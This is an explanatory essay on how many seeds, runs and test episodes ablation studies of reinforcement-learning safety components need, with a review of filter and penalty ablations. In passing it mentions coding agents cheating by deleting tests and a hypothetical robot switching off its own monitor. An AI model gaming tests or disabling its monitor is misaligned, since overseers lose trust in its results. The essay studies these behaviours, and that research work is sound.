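A well-known experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) shows that even averages over five seeds can mislead. The researchers trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. If one group had been the full system and the other an ablation, the difference would have looked like a highly significant effect of the removed component.

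There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split shows that this can happen, but not how often. The result was still worrying because few researchers used more than five runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Some researchers also reported only their best runs. Henderson and colleagues criticised this practice, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several well-known codebases contained code to search for the best seed. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing a new component's best run with the baseline's average therefore produces an apparent gain even if the component does nothing.

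Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured this problem on a larger scale. They took five algorithms that learn Atari games from two to three hours of play and trained each one 100 times on each of 26 games. Each run's score was an average over 100 test episodes. They then drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a researcher with three, five or ten runs might have reported.

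Agarwal and colleagues found that published median scores were far too high for some algorithms and far too low for others. DER was probably a better algorithm than OTR, although OTR's published score was higher. CURL's developers had scored it using maximum rather than final results. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL's published figure. Median scores became reasonably precise only with 50 to 100 runs. Even when two groups of 100 runs came from the same algorithm, one group could appear 20% better or worse than the other. The researchers accepted that so many runs are impractical for most teams, but argued that teams should at least report the uncertainty.

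### Does this still happen with language models?

The spread between seeds can be small in recent reinforcement learning of language models, but so can the gains. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method, Cue-GRPO, with the standard GRPO on competition mathematics. These are the differences in percentage points:

| Seed | Correct on the first attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
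|---|---|---|
| 42, the main experiment | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

With the main seed alone, the new method seems to improve both measures. Adding two more seeds removes the gain on the first measure but not the second. Other gains have held up better across seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a method called VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points when a smaller model trained with three seeds, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with a larger one. In *DAGent*, the standard deviations stayed below 1.6 points, and no seed reversed the ranking of the two main methods.

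Other kinds of training can vary more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 points between seeds when researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on Greek. No change they made to the data or the training recipe had an effect that large. The models reasoned in Greek with every seed, but the rate at which they failed to answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. So researchers can't use the spread in task success to predict how much a safety measure will vary. The researchers recommend repeating a run with a new seed before starting the ablations, because otherwise they can't know which differences are large enough to discuss.

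Safety behaviour varies between seeds too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes sets of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looks at models that start to misbehave in many areas after narrow training on insecure code. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested did so consistently across seeds, so a verdict on any of the other ten may depend on the seed.

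Chang and colleagues separated several sources of this variation. They started with 25 recipes for pretraining data and three pretraining runs per recipe. Each of the 75 resulting models then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Differences between the 150 finished models in how often they failed to refuse harmful prompts divided as follows:

| Source | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
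|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12 to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Order of examples in safety training | 19% | 11 to 37% |

The intervals are wide, and these were small models with a billion parameters. But the result is a problem for anyone who ablates part of safety training, because most developers can afford to repeat only that last stage, which leaves out the variation from pretraining. That variation matters even more for which prompts succeed. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts, while two from different runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811. A safeguard that covers one model's weak points may therefore miss some in the next model, even if the developer makes no deliberate changes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning is rarely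 compared across several seeds because of the expense.

### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose a researcher trains three robots with a penalty and three without, finds no clear benefit, and adds more runs until a test gives p < 0.05. If the penalty does nothing, a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing after each of five equal batches raises that to about 14%, because every test is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Researchers can avoid this by deciding on the number of runs beforehand or by using a test designed for repeated checks.

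### "Not significant" and "no effect"

The opposite mistake is to treat a result that isn't significant as proof that a component does nothing. Agarwal and colleagues list this among the common misreadings of statistical tests. In Liu's ten-seed comparison, adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 0.006, with p = 0.68. The 95% interval implied by that p-value runs from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.03. Memory could therefore be harmless or as harmful as reflection, whose estimated loss of 0.040 was significant.

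Verma retracted an early claim that compressing a model to four-bit numbers didn't reduce its quality. The claim was based on a comparison using a single seed, and it did not hold up when Verma later checked it against the variation between seeds. A conclusion such as "removing this monitor makes no difference" needs the same check, especially when someone plans to remove the monitor because of it.

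### Significant results can be the most exaggerated

A small study that does find a significant effect may still give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a penalty truly prevents 0.2 collisions per episode, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.5. With three runs per version, the standard error of the difference is

0.5 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.41.

If the researcher already knows the standard deviation, the estimate has to be more than 1.96 × 0.41, or 0.8 collisions, from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Every significant estimate is therefore at least four times the size of the true effect. Only about 8% of such studies would reach significance, and about one in eleven of those would have the wrong sign and report that the penalty causes collisions. Of all such studies, significant or not, 31% would have the wrong sign.

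If journals and company reports favour significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated ones. An engineer who installs the penalty expecting it to prevent 0.8 collisions will see a smaller reduction, even though the penalty's true effect has not changed.

### When one run is enough

One run can prove that something is possible. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies of how an algorithm behaves, and they value both. If one robot learns to switch off its own monitor, the training procedure can produce such robots, and results from more seeds couldn't refute that. One run can't establish safety in the same way, because a robot that leaves its monitor alone doesn't show that the next one will.

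A very large effect can also be clear despite the variation between runs. Two single runs of the same version differ by chance with a standard deviation of √2 × σ_run, so a difference of more than about 2.8 × σ_run would be surprising. *QLPO* (2026), which presents a method for shortening a model's answers, reports three-seed results that can be checked against this figure. Answers became 49% shorter in one model and 27% shorter in another, or about 4.7 and 2.6 times the standard deviation between runs. A single pair of runs would probably have been enough to detect the first reduction, but not reliably the second. The accuracy gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points were smaller than the standard deviation. σ_run can't be estimated from a single run, so the researcher has to take it from earlier work on a similar agent and the same measure. Few people would need more seeds to believe the jumps from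 0 to about 97% in the LoopHarness attack table, at least for those particular attacks.

A researcher can sometimes put limits on the variation using data from a single run. Verma used one seed to test a technique that speeds up a language model by guessing several words ahead, and measured how many guessed words the model accepted. This varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.082, and results differed by only 1.6 percentage points across randomness settings. Verma concluded that the estimate was good to within about 2 points. The same reasoning would suit the delay that a monitor adds to a finished agent, since thousands of actions provide thousands of measurements. Verma rejects it for gains from training and for claims that a method is stable, because those depend on differences between runs.

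Verma also had a result that failed to repeat because a software library had changed. Anyone relying on one run should record the versions of the model, the software and the test script, so that a later discrepancy caused by a version change isn't mistaken for random variation.

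## How many training runs and test episodes does an ablation need?

The number needed depends on how much results vary between training runs and on the smallest effect worth detecting. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 of 66 papers didn't discuss multiple training runs, and it notes that the field has no standard number of runs. However, a researcher can fairly easily calculate how many a particular ablation needs.

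### From a standard deviation to a number of runs

Suppose collisions per episode vary between training runs with a standard deviation s, and a researcher trains n robots with a penalty and n without. Each average has a variance of s²/n. Variances add when we subtract one independent average from another, so the standard error of the difference is

√(s²/n + s²/n) = s√(2/n).

At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. To have 80% power, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. If Δ is the difference to detect, setting 2.8 × s√(2/n) equal to Δ gives

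n = 2 × 2.8² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (s/Δ)².

Detecting a difference as large as s therefore takes about 16 runs per configuration. Detecting the effect of a penalty that prevents 0.2 collisions when s is 0.5 takes about 100, far more than almost anyone does.

An interaction combines the averages of four configurations, so its variance is 4s²/n and its standard error is 2s/√n. The same reasoning gives these totals:

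| Effect to detect | Configurations | Runs per configuration | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of s | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Interaction of s | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| Interaction of s/2 | 4 | 126 | 504 |

The last row is often the realistic case. If component A has an effect of s alone and s/2 when B is present, their interaction is s/2, and detecting it takes about sixteen times as many runs as detecting A's effect.

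### Why small samples need more than the formula says

The figure of 1.96 assumes that the researcher already knows s. Usually they have to estimate it from the same few runs, and the t-distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier. Patterson and colleagues give the multiplier for a 95% interval around a single average as 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten. Here is what this does to the smallest difference that a two-sided comparison can detect with 80% power:

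| Runs per configuration | Normal formula | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3s | 3.1s |
| 5 | 1.8s | 2.0s |
| 10 | 1.3s | 1.3s |
| 20 | 0.9s | 0.9s |
| 30 | 0.7s | 0.7s |

The normal formula is badly wrong at three runs and close enough from about ten.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer trained two versions of the DDPG algorithm on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, with five seeds each. The versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). Their power calculation gave a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five seeds, and a 19% chance with ten. They then trained ten of each version and got p = 0.0037. The 51% and 19% figures fit a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would need about 13 seeds per version to get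 the chance of a miss below 20%.

The estimate of s is the weak point of any such calculation. Colas and colleagues show that a pilot with five runs can easily give an estimate of 0.6 when s is really 1. For an effect of 0.9, the researcher would then plan 7 runs per configuration instead of 17, and would detect the effect less than half the time. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs per configuration, and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives. Few teams can do 20 pilot runs for every configuration, but many have old runs of their baseline that they could use as pilot runs.

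Baseline runs can mislead too. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out that a method that fails everywhere varies little between seeds. If a robot without safeguards hits a shelf in every episode with every seed, its results will hardly vary, while the full system might work well with some seeds and badly with others.

The choice of test also matters. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both configurations have the same spread. That suits safety components, since a penalty may well change how consistent the results are. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The bootstrap repeatedly samples from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies. When they compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the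 time instead of the intended 5%.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default because results from training runs often don't follow a bell curve. But in their PuddleWorld example, where about one run in twenty fails badly, the bootstrap needed about 20 runs to give accurate confidence intervals.

### When more episodes stop helping

The s in these formulas includes noise from the test episodes as well as differences between runs:

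s² = σ²_run + σ²_episode / E,

where E is the number of test episodes per run. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same split for programs that improve agents automatically. With the earlier values of σ_run = 0.5 collisions and σ_episode = 1, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes this many runs:

| Test episodes per run | s | Runs needed per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 22 |
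| 40 | 0.52 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 16 |

Going from 1 episode to 10 saves 57 training runs per configuration. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves one. If training a robot costs c_run and testing it for one episode costs c_episode, the number of episodes that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is

E = (σ_episode / σ_run) × √(c_run / c_episode).

If a training run costs 10,000 times as much as a test episode, that comes to 200 episodes per run. Beyond 200, the money is better spent on training another robot.

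Results that are statistically significant within one training run can also contradict those from another. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained the same policy three times with a reward for accuracy and measured a "dependence gap" of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. Treating the three runs as three data points gives an average of 0.029 and a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.26, which is a much fairer description of what is known.

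### Pairing the seeds

A cheaper way to gain precision is to train both configurations with the same seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. If a seed gives the robot an awkward warehouse, both versions have to cope with it, and some of the bad luck cancels when we subtract. The variance of the average difference becomes

2s²(1 − ρ) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the two configurations' results across seeds. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, from 16 per configuration to about 8. Krishnamachari gives an equivalent rule that skips ρ: find the standard deviation of the per-seed differences, call it s_d, and use about 8 × (s_d/Δ)² pairs.

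*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) tested seed pairing in a simulated economy where a learning government sets taxes, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero. When the analysis ignored the pairing, the same 44 runs gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, so the result was inconclusive.

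Sharma suggests that training settled into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely decided which, and that basic income then changed only the details. Safety components may change training more. A filter that rarely acts could leave most of a robot's training unchanged, but a penalty might send the robot down different aisles from the first hour, and the shared seed would then do little to keep the paired runs similar. Pairing gains nothing if the paired results are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise if they are negatively correlated. The pilot runs will give a rough idea of the correlation, ρ.

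Pairing can also fail when the agent and its environment share a random number generator. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents that start from the same seed, one of which has a slightly larger neural network. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the program then chooses a different starting position for each agent. Giving the environment and the agent separate generators prevents this. Krishnamachari goes further by generating the whole workload in advance, such as the arrival times of jobs, and replaying it to each version.

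### The smallest p-value that n pairs can give

Pairs allow a simple test that doesn't assume a bell curve. If a component does nothing, each per-seed difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs, and the test counts how many would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Nothing is more extreme than every difference pointing the same way, which happens in two patterns, all plus and all minus. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ:

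| Pairs | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

With five pairs, the result can't be significant at the 5% level, even if the component helps enormously with every seed. With six pairs it can, but only if all six differences are in the same direction. The exact form of the widely used Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same limit. A paired t-test can reach significance with five pairs, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed.

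Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach ran into this limit in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026). Their agents direct electric cars to charging stations in simulations of two Moroccan cities. An earlier ablation had compared two reward functions, one of which added a penalty for congestion, gave congestion more weight and made the agent look further ahead. Because all three changed at once, even a clear result couldn't have been credited to the penalty. The ablation covered six traffic scenarios and four outcome measures, for a total of 24 tests, each with seven paired seeds.

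For morning traffic in Tangier, three measures got worse under the new reward. The share of completed trips, for example, fell from 81.2% to 78.1% (p = 0.047). The lowest p-value among the 24 tests was 0.031, but after correction for the number of tests, it had to be under 0.0021 to be significant. A test on seven pairs can't give a p-value below 0.016, so no result could have passed, whatever effect the new reward had. Passing would have required at least ten pairs, all differing in the same direction.

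The pairing was also weaker than it looked. A later code audit found that station failures and the agents' random choices shared one random number generator, so the pattern of failures differed in all 42 pairs. Charging demand had its own seed and matched in every pair. Moumni and colleagues then did 56 new runs to see whether fixing the generator would change the ablation's conclusion, and found no detectable change. This is only mildly reassuring, because with seven seeds and eight tests, no p-value in this check could have met the first threshold of 0.00625 either. Still, the lowest p-value was 0.22, which does not suggest a large effect.

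The audit found other faults in the benchmark. A limit on the size of the reward stayed active when the feature it belonged to was turned off, so the ablation removed only part of the feature. A counter added each rejected vehicle every second instead of once, and in one configuration it averaged 9,402 rejections for 75 vehicles. More seeds would not have exposed either fault. A simple precaution is to log the environment's random events and check that paired runs have the same ones before comparing anything else.

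### No violations in 300 episodes

For rare failures the number of episodes matters again, because a short test may contain none. If an agent causes a violation with probability p in each episode, and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in N episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

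If an agent harms no one in 300 test episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate is about 1%. An agent that harms someone in 1% of episodes has roughly a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without harming anyone. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without harm.

An ablation can miss a component's effect when violations are rare. If neither the full system nor the version without a monitor has a violation in 300 episodes, the monitor might still prevent a violation in one of every hundred episodes. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% with 80% power would take about 4,700 episodes per configuration, so using harder test episodes is usually more practical.

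The same formula applies to training runs, but the limit it gives is much looser. If ten training runs all produce safe robots, the training procedure could still produce a dangerous one up to 26% of the time, because a procedure with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of producing ten safe robots in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a dangerous robot.

### Testing several components at once

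If five components do nothing and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, assuming the tests are independent. With 24 tests it is 71%. There are three common corrections. Bonferroni divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm compares the lowest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Benjamini–Hochberg takes a looser aim and limits the expected share of false claims among the effects reported. These are invented p-values for five removals:

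| Component removed | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Monitor | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Penalty | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Gate | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Written rule | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts one effect, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Holm gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer effects, so Bonferroni is mainly useful for planning, where its fixed limit is convenient. With five tests, detecting a difference of s takes about 24 runs per configuration instead of 16.

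Asking fewer questions avoids some of this burden. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary measure before the experiment and treating the rest as secondary. Patterson and colleagues suggest narrowing the comparison.

Corrections for multiple comparisons make it harder to claim an effect. This is sensible when testing whether a component helps, but when testing whether removing a safeguard does harm, the stricter threshold makes harm easier to miss. An engineer who treats "not significant after correction" as permission to remove the safeguard may remove one that was preventing harm.

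### Showing that a removal does no harm

Claiming that removing a component does no harm requires a separate test to rule out added harm above some margin δ. In a non-inferiority test, the researcher sets δ before seeing the results and checks whether the whole 95% interval for the added harm lies below it. An equivalence test also checks that removal doesn't make the robot much safer, which matters less here because an improvement would be welcome. Krishnamachari advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, rather than choosing a round number.

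If the margin is 0.2 extra collisions per episode, an interval from −0.05 to 0.15 passes, but one from −0.3 to 0.5 fails, even though it includes zero and so the difference would not be significant in an ordinary test.

If removing the component changes nothing, the number of runs needed for 80% power is about 16 × (s/δ)², which is the earlier formula with the margin δ in place of the effect. With s = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, this again gives about 100 runs per configuration. With only ten, the interval extends about 0.47 either side of the estimate, well beyond the 0.2 margin, so the removal would fail the test even if the two averages were identical. I doubt that many published claims that a component is redundant would pass this test.

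Margins also add up. If a team removes five safeguards one after another and allows 0.2 extra collisions per episode each time, the final robot could have one more collision per episode than the original and still pass every test. Comparing every new version with the original full system prevents this.

### Intervals for robust averages, and for the worst runs

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of the interquartile mean (the average without the best and worst quarters of the runs), which has no simple formula for its standard error. With 20 runs, you draw 20 at random with repeats allowed, recalculate the interquartile mean, do this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Krishnamachari warns that the draws must be of whole runs, not single episodes.

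A safety team needs other statistics to describe the worst runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) observe in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often report uncertainty about the average when they should report how much individual runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood propose statistics based on percentiles. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which cover a chosen share of the agents a training procedure would produce. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval approaches the true spread instead of shrinking towards zero width as a confidence interval does.

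A one-sided version that doesn't assume results follow a bell curve needs 29 runs. With that many, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of future robots will do no worse than the worst one observed, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

### Screening first, then confirming

With many components, a two-stage plan can greatly reduce the number of training runs. For ten components and an effect of s worth detecting, testing the full system and all ten removals in one stage, with a Bonferroni correction, takes about 27 runs in each of 11 configurations, or 297 in total. A two-stage plan starts by screening the same 11 configurations with five runs each, which takes 55 runs. If three removals look important enough to pursue, confirming them on fresh seeds takes 21 runs each for the full system and the three removals, or 84 more. The total is 139 runs, less than half as many as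 the one-stage test.

The screen will miss some components whose removal does harm. With five runs per configuration, the standard error of a difference is 0.63s. If the researcher pursues only removals that appear to do at least 0.5s of harm, a removal with a true harm of s drops out 21% of the time. Pursuing every removal that appears to do any harm cuts this to 6%, but then about half of the useless components also go through, and most of the saving from screening disappears. Under either rule, a component that drops out has not been properly tested, so it should stay switched on.

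Patterson and colleagues object that this two-stage plan discards the runs from the first stage, and that the narrow interval from the second doesn't reflect uncertainty about which candidate is best. They suggest doing about ten runs of every candidate, then repeating the selection many times on resampled data to see how often the winner changes. They still consider two stages much better than one.

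### What to do with only a few runs

Thirty training runs split across six configurations give five runs each, enough to detect differences of about 2s. The same thirty runs split between the full system and a version with one component removed give fifteen each, enough to detect differences of about 1.1s. A team with a small budget will usually learn more by testing the removal of one component, preferably the one it is most tempted to remove. If it pairs runs by seed, it should plan for at least six pairs.

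The team can test a filter or gate on the robots it already has, so it can spend its money on test episodes instead of new training runs. Testing a penalty still requires new runs. If the team can afford only three, plotting all three results is less misleading than reporting an average with a small error bar.

Researchers also need a rule for failed runs. Krishnamachari advises writing down in advance what will exclude a run, such as a simulator crash, and reporting how many runs the rule removed. A run in which the robot learned to drive into the shelves should be kept, because that behavior is a result. If excluding runs changes the numbers much, readers should see the numbers both with and without those runs.

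If the interval for the effect of removing a safeguard still ranges from a clear benefit to a serious harm, the study hasn't shown whether the safeguard helps or harms the agent. The team can publish each run's seed and score so that a later study can combine them with a few more runs of the same configurations.

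## What have ablations of safety components in reinforcement learning found?

Most of these experiments took place in simulations, with spacecraft, pendulums, small grid worlds and toy cars. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), one of the largest, studied run time assurance, which filters an agent's actions. It trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 configurations.

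Researchers who were suspicious of earlier work on safe reinforcement learning tried to repeat published studies with the original code. They found that some comparisons gave the safe agents easier starting positions, forced the ordinary agents to learn how to recover from crashes, or tuned only the new method. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Four filters and five ways to train

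In the simplest task, the agent has to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. The other two are spacecraft docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second, while obeying a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. Hamilton and colleagues used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns from the actions its current policy has just taken, while SAC also reuses older experience.

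A simplex filter lets the agent act until the last moment, then switches to a simple backup controller. An active set-invariance filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the craft safe. Each type has an explicit version, which uses a safe region computed in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the craft safe. The docking tasks used all four filters, while the pendulum task used only the implicit simplex filter.

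| Training | Filter on in training | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | The task reward |
| Penalty only | No | The task reward, minus a penalty for each violation |
| Filter only | Yes | The task reward |
| Filter and penalty | Yes | The task reward, minus a penalty for each override |
| Corrected actions | Yes | The task reward, with the filter's action recorded as the agent's own |

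The researchers tested each trained agent on 100 episodes. They ran the tests with and without the filter to see whether the agent had come to depend on it.

### What happened when the filter was switched off

These are success rates for PPO agents that trained with the implicit simplex filter:

| Task | Training | Filter on (%) | Filter off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Filter only | 92 | 34 |
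| 2D docking | Filter and penalty | 73 | 46 |
| 3D docking | Filter only | 50 | 44 |
| 3D docking | Filter and penalty | 89 | 92 |

On the pendulum, the same two kinds of training gave 100% success with and without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter, that this is more common with PPO than with SAC, and that penalizing each override makes it less likely.

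They also say that the random seed determines which agents become dependent, and cite the large standard deviations in success as evidence, but those standard deviations follow from the average success rate alone. Each episode counts as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and any set of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For p = 0.34 that is 0.47, the figure they report. It would be the same whether all ten agents docked in about a third of their episodes or a few always docked and the rest never did. A separate success rate for each agent would distinguish these cases.

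Success rates can also hide dependence. With the explicit simplex filter, PPO agents in the 2D task gave these results when the filter was off:

| Training | Success (%) | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47 | 132 |
| Penalty only | 68 | 1.1 |
| Filter only | 83 | 155 |
| Filter and penalty | 89 | 1.2 |
| Corrected actions | 0 | 18 |

The agents trained with only the filter learned to dock, but relied on the filter to keep them within the speed limits. Their docking rate doesn't show this reliance, because it was 85% with the filter on and 83% with it off. With the filter off, they had about 155 violations in an average episode of 230 steps. With it on, the filter overrode them 242 times in an average episode of 349 steps.

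### The penalty did more than the filter

The first four rows of that table cover every combination of the filter and the penalty, although the penalty differs slightly between the two rows that include it. The penalty cut violations by about 99% whether or not the agent had trained with a filter. Training with the filter alone did not reduce violations, so only the penalty taught the agents to obey the limits. The filter raised success by 36 points without the penalty and 21 with it, so their benefits for success partly overlap.

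Across their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues similarly find that shaping the reward is generally more important than keeping the agent safe while it explores. They find that the penalty alone was the most consistent choice, although PPO often did even better with both the penalty and the filter. These findings apply to agents that run without a filter after training. Agents trained with only a penalty could break the rules while they learned, so the researchers recommend using the filter with a penalty where violations during training are unacceptable.

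Their conclusion that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter is harder to judge. In the 2D task with the explicit simplex filter, whose rewards were designed with PPO in mind, SAC agents docked in at most 6% of episodes under any of the five kinds of training. We can't tell from success rates this low whether a filter helps, but we can still compare violations. With the filter off, SAC agents averaged 375 violations at baseline, 398 after training with only the filter, 59 after training with both filter and penalty, and 18 after training with only the penalty, so the advantage of the penalty was not specific to PPO.

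PPO and SAC differed more clearly when the filter's corrected actions were recorded for training. On the pendulum, where the highest possible return is 1,000, PPO agents trained this way scored 851 with the filter and 307 without it, while SAC agents scored about 985 in both tests. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the corrections kept PPO from exploring. Another likely reason is that PPO's updates assume the recorded actions came from its own policy, but some came from the filter.

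Among the filters, the explicit simplex gave the most consistent results. It intervenes late, so the agent sees more varied situations. Active set-invariance filters led to success earlier in training but to lower returns. The implicit filters were erratic. In 3D docking, agents with the implicit set-invariance filter never improved, while in 2D the implicit simplex did badly. Ten seeds are enough to reveal failures this large, but not to rank filters with similar scores. All configurations used the same established training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

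### Removing a filter and its penalty together

*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save communication, provided the system stays stable. The researchers removed the filter and its penalty in one step:

| Task | Average wait with both (seconds) | Average wait with neither (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
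| Cart with a balanced pole | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.222 |

Control also got worse, with a measure of how far the position strayed roughly doubling on the cart and tripling on the quadrotor. The researchers credit the filter for the difference and argue that their task reward alone can't do the filter's job. But they removed the penalty at the same time, and in the docking experiments the penalty was what taught agents to behave safely. Training one version with only the filter and another with only the penalty would show which of them matters here.

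The same paper reports a version in which the agent could no longer choose its waiting time. On the pendulum, the filter overrode 80.6% of that agent's actions, so the results with the filter on reveal little about the agent's own policy.

Language-model training has a similar pair of components. Jiang and colleagues found that strong penalties made coding agents far less likely to cheat, for instance by deleting a test. A sandbox that blocks the deletion would serve as the filter. Developers could train agents with neither component, with each alone and with both, then test them all outside the sandbox. This would show whether an agent had learned to leave the tests alone or only that deleting them doesn't work. As with the docking agents, developers would have to count attempts at cheating as well as solved problems.

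### Penalties for side effects

A collision penalty needs a designer who thought of collisions. Side-effect penalties are an attempt to cover harms that nobody listed, by penalising the agent for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts. At each step the agent receives

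r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a reference state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. (They call s′ the baseline, but it has nothing to do with the baseline agent of an ablation.)

They tried three reference states:

- The starting state is the world as the agent first found it.
- The inaction state is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
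- The stepwise inaction state is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

They combined each with three kinds of deviation measure. Two of these depend on reachability, R(x; y), which is 1 if the agent is already in state y, 0 if it can't get there from x, and in between if getting there takes time. (An undiscounted version ignores the time.) Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the reference state. Relative reachability looks at every state in the world, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

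d = (1 / number of states) × the sum, over all states y, of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Attainable utility replaces states with a set of reward functions, which may be random. For each reward function, V(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from state s. The measure is the average of |V(s′) − V(s)| over the reward functions.

In the box world of Leike and colleagues, the choice of measure can affect which route the agent takes. The shorter route traps the box in a corner, while the longer one pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact reference state, so unreachability is 1 for both and the agent takes the shorter one. Suppose the world has 100 states, and pushing the box right puts 5 of them out of reach, while pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach. Relative reachability then gives penalties of 0.05 and 0.60,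 so the agent has a reason to take the longer route.

### Which part of the penalty causes which mistake

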